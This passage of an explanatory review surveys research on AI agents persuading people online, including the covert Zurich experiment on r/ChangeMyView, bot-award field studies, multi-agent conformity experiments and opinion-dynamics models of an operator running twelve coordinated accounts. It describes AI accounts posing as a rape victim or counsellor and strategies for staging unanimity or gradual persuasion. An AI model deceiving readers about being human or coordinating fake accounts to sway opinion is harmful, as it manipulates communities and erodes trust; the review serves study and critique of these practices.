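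None of this shows whether the arguments or the invented speakers earned the deltas. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare their labels with the deltas, and the archive doesn't record which arm each comment belonged to. According to The Decoder, the invented identities were apparently part of the personalised arm. But if each arm produced about a third of the archived comments, that arm can't account for the full 43%, and at least one in seven comments from the other two arms must also have had an invented speaker.

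The similar results for the personalised and generic agents also don't show whether invented speakers made the agents more persuasive. If invented speakers appeared mostly in the personalised arm, the results suggest they added little, although the margin of error is wide enough to allow a moderate effect. If they were equally common in both arms, comparing the arms can't measure their effect.

Comparing the delta rates of archived comments with and without an invented speaker could mislead, because the topic of a post may affect both the agent's choice and the result. An agent is more likely to claim a painful past under a post about sexual violence than under one about supermarket chicken, and posters may be more or less open to persuasion on such topics. A fair test would write two versions of each argument, one with an invented speaker and one without, and choose between them at random.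 To detect a difference between delta rates of 18% and 13% with 80% power, it would need about 820 surviving posts for each version, while the Zurich experiment had 478 altogether.

Language model agents do not need to invent human speakers to persuade people. In Tomaino's experiments, people changed their minds more when they thought the same kind of text came from an AI. But those discussions were about topics such as when to exercise, where a speaker's life story matters little. On sexual violence or racism, many readers would give special weight to a survivor's or victim's account, with good reason if it were real.

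### The dispute over consent

The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told members on 26 April. The CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025) set out their objections, beginning with the forum's ban on undisclosed AI content. The moderators would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They gave examples of the agents' invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. They also objected that the researchers had profiled people without permission and had switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again.

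The researchers also made false claims in their instructions to the model that guessed posters' characteristics. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, which published the instructions, the researchers told the model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

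The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the experiment. They argued that people who know about a persuasion study may behave differently, and that real manipulators don't warn anyone. They had chosen a forum where people ask for opposing arguments, and a team member had read every comment before it was posted. They also said that no comment advocated a harmful position, which is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's report that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

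Their point about realism is stronger. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum and hadn't experimented on anyone without consent. An archive can show which arguments people rate as better, but the people who posted in it can't respond to a new argument. Studies that alter real web pages, as Outer Limits does, come closer to a real forum, but their participants still know they are in a study.

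The experiment could have damaged the forum even if every comment had been harmless. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes her and Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado, who rejected the idea that such deception is low-risk. The bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou told The Washington Post that a study's social value can sometimes justify deception, and that researchers should engage with the communities they study when they plan the work.

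The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It also told the moderators that suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities.

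The researchers then decided not to publish. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out that their results may therefore never be fully assessed. Other researchers can't check, for example, whether deletions were equally common in all three arms. The article also notes that some of the supposedly human comments may have come from AI, which would blur the comparison with people.

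### The same message from a person and a bot

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, kept the message almost constant and varied the apparent sender. The Zurich experiment lacked this kind of comparison, although the accounts in this study gave awards and made no arguments. The researchers selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced Reddit users from 12 forums on subjects such as careers, saving money and books. They randomly chose whether to leave each user alone or give an award worth one dollar. The award came from an account that either looked human or introduced itself as a bot. A short message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. Combining the two types of account with the four messages, and adding the untreated group, gave nine conditions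 of about 270 users each.

Users were more likely to thank the apparent human than the bot, and they thanked the human less often for a lottery award than for one that praised their logic or integrity. They had evidently noticed who gave the award and why. But no award made them post more over the next 12 hours. After a lottery award from the bot, they posted less than the untreated group ($p=0.027$), wrote fewer words ($p=0.009$) and used a less positive tone ($p=0.037$).

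Oda and colleagues also looked for spillover by counting the votes and replies that other people gave to each user's later contributions. In one condition, where an apparent human praised the user's integrity, those contributions received more votes than the untreated group's ($p=0.048$), but the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The other effects are not much more secure. Eight kinds of award and nine outcomes give 72 comparisons with the untreated group. If no award had any effect, about 3.6 of these should still fall below $p=0.05$, and the study found four. The results look somewhat better among users who had replied to the award, but people who answer a message may be spending more time on Reddit that day. The safest finding is that people are more likely to reply to someone who appears human. That could help an agent start a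 conversation, whether or not it can change anyone's mind.

The experiment also deceived users and did not get their informed consent. The accounts that looked human ran on the same software as the bot, and the praise had nothing to do with what the user had written. But the risks were much smaller because the researchers avoided sensitive topics and the "human" described itself only as a longtime Reddit reader who wanted to give awards. The researchers had ethical approval and planned to announce the experiment on Reddit once they published it.

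They had considered having GPT-4 add a public comment to each award to study the effect on bystanders. They gave up because the comments were generic and repetitive, and making them varied and believable was extremely difficult. The Zurich team's 16 drafts and tournament may have been one way around this problem, since a judge can discard the blandest drafts.

### An open AI account on YouTube

Logé and Ghori (2025), in *Truth Sleuth & Trend Bender AI Agents to fact-check YouTube videos*, posted AI-written comments on 12 videos from an account that openly described itself as an AI. The videos were about dieting or came from the "manosphere", a set of online communities hostile to feminism. One agent extracted claims from a video and checked them against Wikipedia, Google Search and a database of fact-checks. A second agent used the results to write a comment, scored the draft on seven criteria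 and revised it.

YouTube removed three of the 12 comments, four got no reaction, and five received likes or replies. One became the most-liked comment under its video, which claimed that avocados could become poisonous. A user replied to one comment with "CHATGPT" and laughing emojis, and did not engage further. Logé and Ghori had no control group and did not ask anyone for their stance, so the likes may have come from viewers who already doubted the video.

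Logé and Ghori suspected that YouTube's moderation system was removing the agent's comments because of the links or the open admission of being a bot, so they left out the links and waited several hours between comments. More of the comments then stayed up, but they were less informative. Citing evidence had been one of the seven criteria for a good comment, and viewers now had no link to follow. In tests on 105 claims with known answers, the agent was wrong in 7% of the cases where it gave a verdict, and without sources viewers would have had trouble spotting these errors.

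## Agents among people in groups and small networks

The covert agents on r/ChangeMyView nearly always worked alone, posting one comment per discussion. The operator in the bus-lane example has twelve accounts, all of which can reply under Dana Reed's post. They could sway readers by supplying more arguments, or merely because there are twelve of them. An experiment can separate these two effects by keeping the arguments the same and changing only the number of agents that present them.

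### The same arguments from one, three or five agents

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 94 people. Each participant chatted with one, three or five agents about self-driving cars and about whether violent video games make young people violent. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. A single agent presented all the arguments, while three or five agents took turns presenting the same script. Participants knew they were talking to AI.

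They rated their agreement on a scale from 1 to 6 before and after. When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. The 0.67-point gap equals about 13 points on a scale of 0 to 100, roughly the effect of a whole conversation with a leading model in the 2026 contests against debaters. But each group had only about 30 people, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 4 to 22 points, and effects detected in small studies tend to be overestimates. The number of agents made a significant difference on only one of the two topics.

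Participants' own accounts suggest that the extra agents added pressure and did not make the arguments more convincing:

| What participants reported | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| Some change of opinion, when agents disagreed | 18% | 29% | 37% |
| Finding the arguments convincing, when agents disagreed | 32% | 27% | 36% |

The percentages for pressure come from only one, four and six people, but a questionnaire showed the same pattern. On a seven-point scale, people with five agents rated the pressure to agree 0.7 to 0.8 points higher than people with one. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, normative influence rose with the number of agents, but informational influence did not. One participant compared the five agents to a high school clique. Some of the pressure also came from a further agent, which hosted the discussion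 and pointed out that the others all agreed.

Song and colleagues suggest that people treat agreement among AI agents as repetition because they assume the agents all draw on the same data. Dana's readers, who take the twelve accounts for neighbours, might also treat their agreement as evidence, but this experiment can't show how much that would add.

Five agents did not shift opinion significantly more than one. Song and colleagues attribute this to a backlash, in which five opponents push so hard that people defend their freedom to disagree, but the evidence for this is thin. Views became more extreme with five agents than with three only when the agents *agreed* with the participant. When the agents disagreed, their number made no significant difference to how extreme participants' views became ($p=0.39$), and the share of participants who reported changing their minds was highest with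 five. With a group of 30, the study could also have missed a real effect by chance. In a separate experiment about two paintings, *The More, The Stronger?* (2025) found that five agents shifted opinions more than one did. Influence may level off after three agents or keep rising, but neither study shows that it reverses.

### Unanimous panels and lone dissenters

Agents that share an operator can always agree, while independent advisers sometimes disagree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied both cases with 348 people in Japan. Participants read short profiles and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answer. Each adviser was a small statistical model that was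 right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put its reasons into words.

Whether the advisers agreed made a large difference to how often people switched to the advice, but the number of advisers had no consistent effect. The table covers panels of three advisers.

| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel | Switched to a two-to-one majority | Kept a correct answer when a unanimous panel was wrong | Kept a correct answer when a two-to-one majority was wrong |
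|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

In the income task, people with a correct answer gave it up about four times in five when all three advisers were wrong, and two times in five when one adviser agreed with them. In panels of five, a single dissenter reduced switching in the other two tasks. In Asch's experiments with human groups, one ally also greatly weakened the pressure of a majority.

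Larger panels may have had no more influence overall because they agree less often. Adding an honest adviser to a panel adds an opinion but may end the panel's unanimity. An operator decides what every account writes, so it can add accounts and keep them unanimous. Real neighbours can still disagree in the same thread, though, and the results suggest that even one who does so early could matter a good deal.

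The comparison between unanimous and divided panels is not randomised. The statistical models tended to agree on the easier profiles, and their unanimous advice was right more often, so following it was partly sensible. People who disagreed with all three advisers may also have been less sure of their own answer. Most people have no strong view about a stranger's income.

In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) randomised how many agents opposed the participant in each round, and compared factual questions with questions of value. Their 127 participants, from Britain and the United States, each discussed one question of each kind with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds of chat. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one agent opposed the participant and two supported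 them. The diffusion condition began in the same way, but one of the supportive agents changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On factual questions, the majority produced the largest and earliest changes of opinion, while people facing a lone dissenter changed more slowly. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the three conditions hardly differed, and opinions moved less overall. Results from the income task may therefore not apply to politics. A debate about a bus lane, for example, contains both kinds of question. Whether buses lose eleven minutes is a matter of fact, while the choice between faster buses and easier parking depends on what people care about. Twelve agreeing accounts may be more likely to convince people that buses lose eleven minutes than to change which option they prefer.

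The reported changes of opinion on factual questions count movement in either direction, so on the study's scale from −50 to 50, a participant who goes from 20 to 5 has changed by 15 points, and so has one who goes from 20 to 35. Some participants became more convinced of their original view when the agents opposed them. In an analysis that kept the direction of movement, the change associated with the majority was about four points and just missed statistical significance ($p=0.052$). Three opponents may also have raised more objections than one, so the effect may not be due only to the number of opponents.

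A shorter paper on the same experiment, Lee and Lee (2026), *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, reports that on factual questions, people's confidence rose quickly in the majority condition. It rose later in the diffusion condition, but by the end it was 0.77 standard deviations higher than in the minority condition. Watching agents change their positions one by one seems to have felt like evidence accumulating. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports a similar effect from an earlier experiment, in which watching a humanoid robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. Two of Dana's accounts could stage this kind of persuasion in front of the whole town.

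Staging can backfire. Participants in the experiment suspected coordination when agents sounded repetitive or scripted, and often kept their original view. Agents that changed sides without explanation also aroused suspicion, and some participants dismissed the supportive agents in the minority condition as "yes-men". These participants knew they were talking to AI. Readers who think the agents are their neighbours may be slower to become suspicious, but may react more strongly if they find out.

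### When agents are part of the group

All these experiments placed one person among agents, but in most online groups people still outnumber agents. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied the share of agents in groups of 24. The members met in random pairs for 40 rounds. In each round, both partners wrote one sentence describing the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were, and people earned more money for higher scores. A group could therefore settle on a common description without discussing it as a whole group.

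| Agents | People | Similarity of final descriptions | Compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

The group with three agents agreed more closely than the all-human group, and it largely used human descriptions, such as a sitting rabbit. With eight or twelve agents, people adapted to the agents more than the agents adapted to people, but neither side adapted enough for the group to settle on a common description. With 18 agents, agreement rose again, but the group now used the agents' style of description, which referred to triangles, squares and asymmetry.

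No agent had instructions to lead the group. All the agents ran on the same model, so they started with similar descriptions, and they changed their wording less from round to round than people did. A person who met several agents in a row read nearly the same sentence each time and earned more by writing something closer to it. When the researchers told eight agents to stick more firmly to their own wording, agreement in the group fell by another 9.6%, but the agents had more influence over the ideas in whatever description emerged.

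People agreed less with the final description in the group with 18 agents than in the group with three. In groups with up to 50% agents, they were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they thought was an AI. This reluctance reversed in the group with 18 agents, but that finding comes from only six people.

The numbers of participants imply that each row of the table describes a single group, so the dip in the middle is hard to interpret. The researchers also ran a group with eight agents on a smaller model, and its final similarity was 0.725 rather than 0.534. They conclude that agents need a capable model to keep their wording consistent and so pull people towards it. That may be right, but the gap could also reflect variation between groups with the same number of agents. Distinguishing these explanations would require several groups for each share of agents.

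Agreeing on a description also differs from changing a contested opinion. Participants have no prior stance on a tangram and lose nothing by calling it a rabbit. Both partners earn money by matching, so it makes sense for one to adopt the other's description even if they think it a poor one. A shopkeeper who expects a bus lane to drive away customers gains nothing by repeating its supporters' words. The experiment shows how agents can influence a group's vocabulary. That could matter in politics, for instance if a town comes to talk about "the rush-hour delay" instead of "the parking cut", but separate evidence is needed to show that a change in vocabulary changes people's opinions.

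The relevant share in an online group is probably the share of comments, not of members. Twelve accounts are only 0.3% of the 4,000 members in Dana's town group. But if only forty other people comment regularly, the twelve accounts make up 23% of the 52 commenters everyone else reads. An operator could reach the shares in this experiment fairly cheaply in a small town, but not in a national debate.

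### Passing a statement through a network

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, chose a contested question, whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. They arranged 25 positions in a square grid and gave each a statement, 14 in favour of the claim and 11 against. A participant at each position read its current statement and those of its neighbours, chose one and rewrote it. The rewritten version replaced the position's statement, and a new participant took over. After eight rounds, a statement could have been rewritten by many participants and reached positions far from where it started.

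The researchers coded each statement as 1 (for the claim), −1 (against) or 0 (neutral), and measured polarisation as the variance of these numbers. The variance began at about 0.99. By the last round, it had fallen to 0.45 in a network of people, to an average of 0.36 in networks of Grok agents and to 0.20 in a network with equal numbers of both. In the mixed network, statements against the claim disappeared.

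This doesn't yet show that agents help people agree. The researchers ran the human network and the mixed network once each. They ran the all-agent network 21 times, and the confidence interval for its average implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 across runs. If the human and mixed networks vary nearly as much, the 0.25 difference between their single runs could easily be chance.

A further problem is that participants had to choose and write what the *group* would most likely agree with. Their statements may have differed from their own views, so we can't tell from such a network whether anyone changed their mind about red meat. The wording of the task matters at least for agents. When the researchers asked agents for their own opinion instead, the final polarisation was 0.57, significantly higher than the 0.36 under the original instructions. The method is promising, since a researcher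 could place an injected agent at one position, repeat the experiment many times and measure how far its statement spreads. Participants would also have to report their own stances.

### A truthful bot among each person's contacts

For *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,265 Americans around the 2024 presidential election and brought them together online in batches of 10 to 28. People in each batch rated three statements, two false and one true, on a single topic such as immigration or inflation. The five-point scale ran from strong disbelief to strong belief.

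Participants rated each statement and wrote down their reasons. The control group then saw the ratings and reasons of three other people, while the treatment group saw those of two people and a bot. Everyone could then revise their rating. Finally, participants chose three of six accounts to follow, which for the treatment group included the bot. The accounts they followed were more likely to reappear in the next round.

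The bot used GPT-4o-mini. The researchers told it whether the statement was true, and it searched a database of more than 70,000 news articles for supporting facts. It then wrote up to four sentences in a style that another program predicted the participant would like. Some bots stressed the credibility of their sources, some stressed the evidence, and others expressed empathy. Participants knew that a bot might be present, but the researchers did not identify it.

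Treated participants moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, and control participants moved 0.10. The difference of 0.25 points equals about six points on a scale of 0 to 100. That is a sizeable effect for four sentences, although the researchers measured it within minutes and did not check whether it lasted. The preprint's first table swaps the treatment and control labels, but its text and figures give the treatment group the larger shift. So do the supplementary results, in which treated participants moved by at least 0.21 on average whether or not they followed the bot.

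The experiment doesn't show that tailoring caused the effect, since no group had an untailored bot. Besides being an AI, the bot differed from the person it replaced because it had the right answer and could cite articles, while the other participants had only what they remembered. A well-informed human with the same four sentences might have done just as well.

### Whom people chose to follow

About 70% of treated participants followed the bot at least once, which sounds like a success. But they had to choose three of six accounts in each round. Someone who chose at random would follow the bot half the time, and would do so at least once in three rounds with probability

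$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 87.5\%.$$

Participants differed widely in how often they followed the bot. About 38% followed it in all three rounds and 30% never did, whereas random choice would put 12.5% in each group. On average, participants followed the bot in somewhere between 49% and 60% of rounds. Control participants followed the most accurate person available about as often as treated participants followed the bot ($p=0.12$), so people may have followed the bot for its accuracy rather than for anything specific to bots.

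Treated participants also seemed to follow more accurate people. Proma and colleagues scored each followed account from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate). They left out the most accurate account in each round so that the bot would not improve the average. The remaining accounts averaged 1.55 in the treatment group and 2.02 in the control group.

Some of this gap may come from the way the researchers calculated it. Suppose three people have scores of 1, 2 and 3. A control participant follows all three, the calculation drops the 1, and the others average 2.5. A treated participant follows the bot and two of the three people, chosen at random. The calculation drops the bot, and the two people average 2. The gap of 0.5 is about as large as the one in the experiment, yet the treated participant showed no preference for accurate people. This problem arises only when a treated participant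 follows the bot, which happened in about half the rounds, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Treated participants may also have had more accurate people to choose from, because everyone in their batch had already read a bot's messages on the same topic.

If people do choose better-informed contacts after reading a bot's message, the message could keep influencing them through those contacts. A reader of Dana's post might start to follow the town's cycling campaigner and then hear the case for the bus lane every week. An operator would only need to steer people towards certain accounts, and the real residents who run those accounts would then persuade them.

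### The people without a bot

Every treated participant had their own bot, so the experiment provides no evidence about people who never saw one and can't measure the spillover effect defined at the start. The 0.25-point difference combines what participants learned from their own bots with anything they learned from other people who had bots. The interference that complicates experiments in online groups is also present here, but the treated batches included no unexposed people to check for it.

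Researchers could solve this by randomising whole batches. They would give bots to a random half of the members in some batches and to nobody in the others, then compare the people without bots in each. Peers would also need to read reasons written after the bot had replied. In the existing design, they mostly read reasons that people had written before seeing the bot's message about that statement, so a bot's argument had little chance of spreading to peers within a round.

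It would also need many more participants than the 1,265 in the experiment. If the direct effect is 0.25 points and the spillover effect is a fifth of that, as in the bus-lane example, the spillover effect is 0.05 points. The standard deviation of the shifts was about 0.5, so this is a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting it would require about 1,570 people per arm, and more if members of a batch resemble one another.

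### Whether a false message would do as well

The bot always had the right answer and argued for it. Proma and colleagues warn that a malicious bot could work in the same way, but they did not test one. If it were equally persuasive when arguing for a wrong answer, which is the simplest assumption, it would push people 0.25 points away from the truth. Discussion with other people would draw them 0.10 points back, leaving them about 0.15 points less accurate than before.

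Evidence from private conversations supports this assumption. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories nearly as much as it lowered it, as long as it was allowed to lie. The study by Tsuchiya and Baba is closer to a group setting. The advisers' errors were unintentional, but most people still gave up correct answers when all three advisers agreed on a wrong one.

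But other people in a network can object. Someone who remembers the real inflation figure may post it where everyone can see it, and a bot making false claims would then have to compete with a person's correct reason. The results for lone dissenters suggest that even one such objection could help. The bot also had the advantage of its sources, which a bot making false claims would have to fake or do without. Such a bot could palter, misleading people by quoting real articles selectively, but GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories much less persuasively when it had to stay accurate.

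Whether people would keep following a bot that makes false claims is harder to predict. Control participants seemed to favour accurate accounts, yet nobody told them which ratings were right, so they must have relied on what they already knew or on how well others explained themselves. A bot that made false claims about a familiar subject might soon lose its followers. But because language models are good at explanations, it might keep them if the subject were unfamiliar, such as the cost of resurfacing a high street. An experiment could settle this by assigning some participants a truthful bot and others a misleading one, and debriefing them all thoroughly afterwards.

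### AI tools in the hands of ordinary members

A model can also take part in a group without having an account, by helping members write. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025), 680 Americans in groups of five used a site that resembled Reddit to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI. In the others, everyone had one of four tools based on GPT-4o: a chat assistant, feedback on drafts, ideas for starting a conversation, or ready-made replies.

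The ready-made replies bear most directly on opinion. For any comment, the tool offered an agreeing, a neutral and a disagreeing reply. People chose the agreeing reply 49% of the time and the disagreeing one 21%. In the discussion of basic income, the share of agreeing replies was 51%. A reader of such a thread could think the group was more united than it was, even with no operator and no false accounts. However, people also tend to be polite when they write for themselves, so these figures don't show that the tool increased agreement.

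Møller and colleagues do not report whether anyone's stance on the three topics changed. They found that all four tools led to longer comments, with an average of 29 words in groups with the chat assistant and 19 in groups without AI. But people in the groups with the chat assistant or the conversation ideas rated one another's comments as less informative and of lower quality. The researchers also describe a spillover effect in which the later conversation got worse once AI had entered a thread, even among people who weren't using the tool.

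Participants in groups with no AI tools on the site still thought that 14% of the others in their group were using AI. In the groups with tools, the figure was between 38% and 44%. If members of a real forum come to believe that two in five of their neighbours write with AI, they may give less weight to what any of them says. Dana's twelve accounts would then lose some of their influence, and so would a shopkeeper who writes his own posts.

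## Mathematical models of an agent inserted into a network

Four rules for how people respond to one another are common in mathematical models of opinion dynamics. A *stubborn agent*, which influences others but never changes its own stance, has a different effect under each rule.

### Averaging

In the simplest family, usually named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person's next stance is a weighted average of everyone's current stances. Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, write it as

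$$x_i(t+1)=a_{i1}x_1(t)+a_{i2}x_2(t)+\dots+a_{in}x_n(t),$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$, and each person's weights add up to 1. A shopkeeper at 0.20 who gives 0.9 to his own view and 0.1 to a friend at 0.60 moves to 0.24. Everybody does this at once, and then they all do it again.

The group approaches a consensus if every two members give some weight to the same third person, and often under weaker conditions. The consensus depends only on the members Hegselmann and Krause call essential, who belong to a set of people that listens to nobody outside it. A stubborn agent forms such a set by itself. If everyone else listens to the agent, directly or through other people, nobody else is essential, and the whole group ends up at the agent's stance however little weight anyone gives it.

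Real towns don't reach universal agreement, but so many models produced it that in 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a divided community.

### Anchoring to a first opinion

One answer is that people never quite let go of the view they started with. In the model by Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, each person gives a weight $\lambda$ to the current views in the group and $1-\lambda$ to their own first opinion:

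$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)+(1-\lambda)\,x_i(0).$$

As $\lambda$ approaches 1, this becomes DeGroot's model.

Hegselmann and Krause reproduce an example with four people whose opinions start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 on a scale of 0 to 100. The third person's opinion never changes. The others give their initial opinions weights between 0.2 and 0.3, and the group settles at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Under pure averaging with the same influence weights, all four would have ended at 75.

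The same rule can describe the town with the bus lane. Let every resident give weight $\lambda$ to others. Within that, a share $w$ goes to the agent, whose stance is $b$, and the rest goes equally to all the residents. If the town's mean stance starts at $m_0$, it changes by

$$m(t+1)=\lambda\,[\,wb+(1-w)\,m(t)\,]+(1-\lambda)\,m_0.$$

It stops changing when $m(t+1)=m(t)$, which gives

$$m=\frac{\lambda wb+(1-\lambda)m_0}{1-\lambda(1-w)}.$$

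With $\lambda=0.5$, $w=0.1$, $b=1$ and $m_0=0.40$, the mean rises to 0.430 in the first round, then to 0.444 and 0.450, and settles at 0.455. If residents never passed on their changed views, it would stay at 0.430 however long the agent kept posting. The remaining 0.025 comes from residents influencing one another. The ratio of the final shift to the first one is the *network multiplier*, $1/[1-\lambda(1-w)]$, here about 1.8.

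Friedkin and Johnsen derive an equivalent formula for two people, one of whom never changes their opinion. The other person's opinion shifts in total by a fixed proportion of the initial gap between them, here $0.05/0.55$, or 9%. The town as a whole therefore behaves like one person who gives nine tenths of the weight to their own opinion.

With $w$ held at 0.1, the outcome depends heavily on $\lambda$:

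| Weight on others, $\lambda$ | First-round shift | Multiplier | Final mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 1.1 | 0.407 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 1.8 | 0.455 |
| 0.9 | 0.054 | 5.3 | 0.684 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 10 | 1.000 |

The agent wins completely in the last row because the model assumes that people keep no attachment to their first opinion and that the agent posts forever, not because its arguments are better. Suppose that only Dana Reed's 120 readers give her account a tenth of their attention, so that the average $w$ across 20,000 adults is 0.0006. With $\lambda=1$, the whole town still ends up agreeing with her, but the gap between the town and the agent takes about 1,155 rounds to halve, which is more than three years if a round is a day. With $\lambda=0.5$, the final shift is 0.0004.

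An opponent changes the result too. Suppose the shopkeepers run an agent at $b=0$, and it gets the same share of attention, 0.1. Residents now give 0.8 of their outside attention to each other, and the mean settles at

$$\frac{0.5\times0.1\times1+0.5\times0.1\times0+0.5\times0.40}{1-0.5\times0.8}=\frac{0.25}{0.60}\approx0.417.$$

Two equal agents at 0 and 1 pull the town's mean support for the bus lane towards 0.5, so it rose slightly only because it started below that. Had it started at 0.60, the same agents would have lowered it to 0.583. With $\lambda=1$, they would bring it to exactly 0.5 from any starting point.

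### Why a measured shift does not settle the outcome

A persuasion experiment can estimate the first-round shift. In the worked example that shift is $\lambda w(b-m_0)=0.03$, or three points out of 100, which is about what short machine-written messages have achieved. But the shift determines only the product $\lambda w$, which is 0.05 here. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $w$ is 0.1, the town's opinion ends at 0.455. If $\lambda$ is 0.9 and $w$ is 0.056, it ends at 0.60, and if $\lambda$ is 1, it ends at 1. A researcher who measured readers right after the first post could not tell these cases apart.

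Most of a conversation's effect disappears within months, a finding that fits both anchoring and averaging. A persuaded reader drifts back towards their first opinion under anchoring, and towards their unpersuaded friends under averaging. Telling the two models apart therefore requires measuring the friends' opinions too. Under averaging with symmetrical weights, the friends gain exactly what the reader loses, so the town's mean opinion keeps the whole shift. Under anchoring, the shift vanishes from everyone once the agent stops, halving every round if $\lambda=0.5$.

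### Bounded confidence

Under both rules, an agent at 1 can influence a person at 0.05. In the *bounded confidence* model, people ignore stances too far from their own. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, each person averages only the stances within a distance $\varepsilon$ of their own, including their own.

An agent can persuade people it couldn't reach at first if someone with a stance in between passes on its influence. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.25$, a librarian starts at 0.40, a plumber starts at 0.65, and Dana's account stays at 0.90. At first the librarian ignores Dana's account but listens to the plumber, who listens to both. In the first round the plumber stays at 0.65, because that is the average of the three stances, while the librarian moves up to 0.525. After four rounds she is at 0.68, close enough to listen to Dana's account directly, and both residents end at 0.90.

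If all twelve of the operator's accounts argue for 0.90, the plumber jumps to 0.85 in the first round. The librarian has only reached 0.525, so his opinion is now too far from hers for her to listen to him, and she stays at 0.525 permanently. The operator therefore wins over only one person with twelve accounts, compared with two when using a single account.

Hegselmann, in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, found the same effect on a larger scale. He gave 50 ordinary members evenly spaced opinions between 0 and 1, and added between 1 and 50 stubborn "radicals" at 0.9. For some values of $\varepsilon$, adding radicals steadily reduced the number of people they won over. For others, a few radicals won nobody, a slightly larger group won everybody, and a still larger one won fewer again. In this model, one charismatic leader who counts twelve times has the same effect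 as twelve radicals, so an operator gains nothing from using separate accounts. Hegselmann also tested a version where people who listen to radicals begin to accept a narrower range of opinions. This generally reduced the number of converts, because people stopped listening to the neighbours who would have drawn them towards the radicals.

He ran each combination of settings only once, always from the same evenly spaced start, and warned that the uneven clusters of a real population might change the results. Competition between stubborn groups makes the outcome even less predictable. Glass and Glass (2020), in *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, put two such groups into this kind of model and found many cases in which a group of middling size and middling extremity did best. Small changes in the settings could move all the ordinary members from one group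 to the other.

These results also depend on the agent always repeating one position, which is a poor strategy here. If the twelve accounts started at 0.65, then moved to 0.85 and later to 0.90, they would win over both the librarian and the plumber. A language model agent could easily write posts for each stage.

### Thresholds and tipping points

Many choices are yes or no, such as whether to sign a petition. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person a *threshold*, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At the threshold, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. When the threshold is two or more contacts, the spread of the behavior is called a *complex contagion*.

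In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. The person with threshold 0 acts first, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 act. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would act, even though the group's average threshold would be almost the same.

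An injected agent that always acts has no effect in the first group, where everyone would have joined anyway. In the second group, it raises the number acting to two, so both people with threshold 2 join and the cascade continues until everyone has joined. A single account therefore brings in 99 people. If the gap in the thresholds were one person wider, that account would bring in nobody. An operator can predict very little from average persuasiveness in such a model, because the outcome depends on how the thresholds are distributed.

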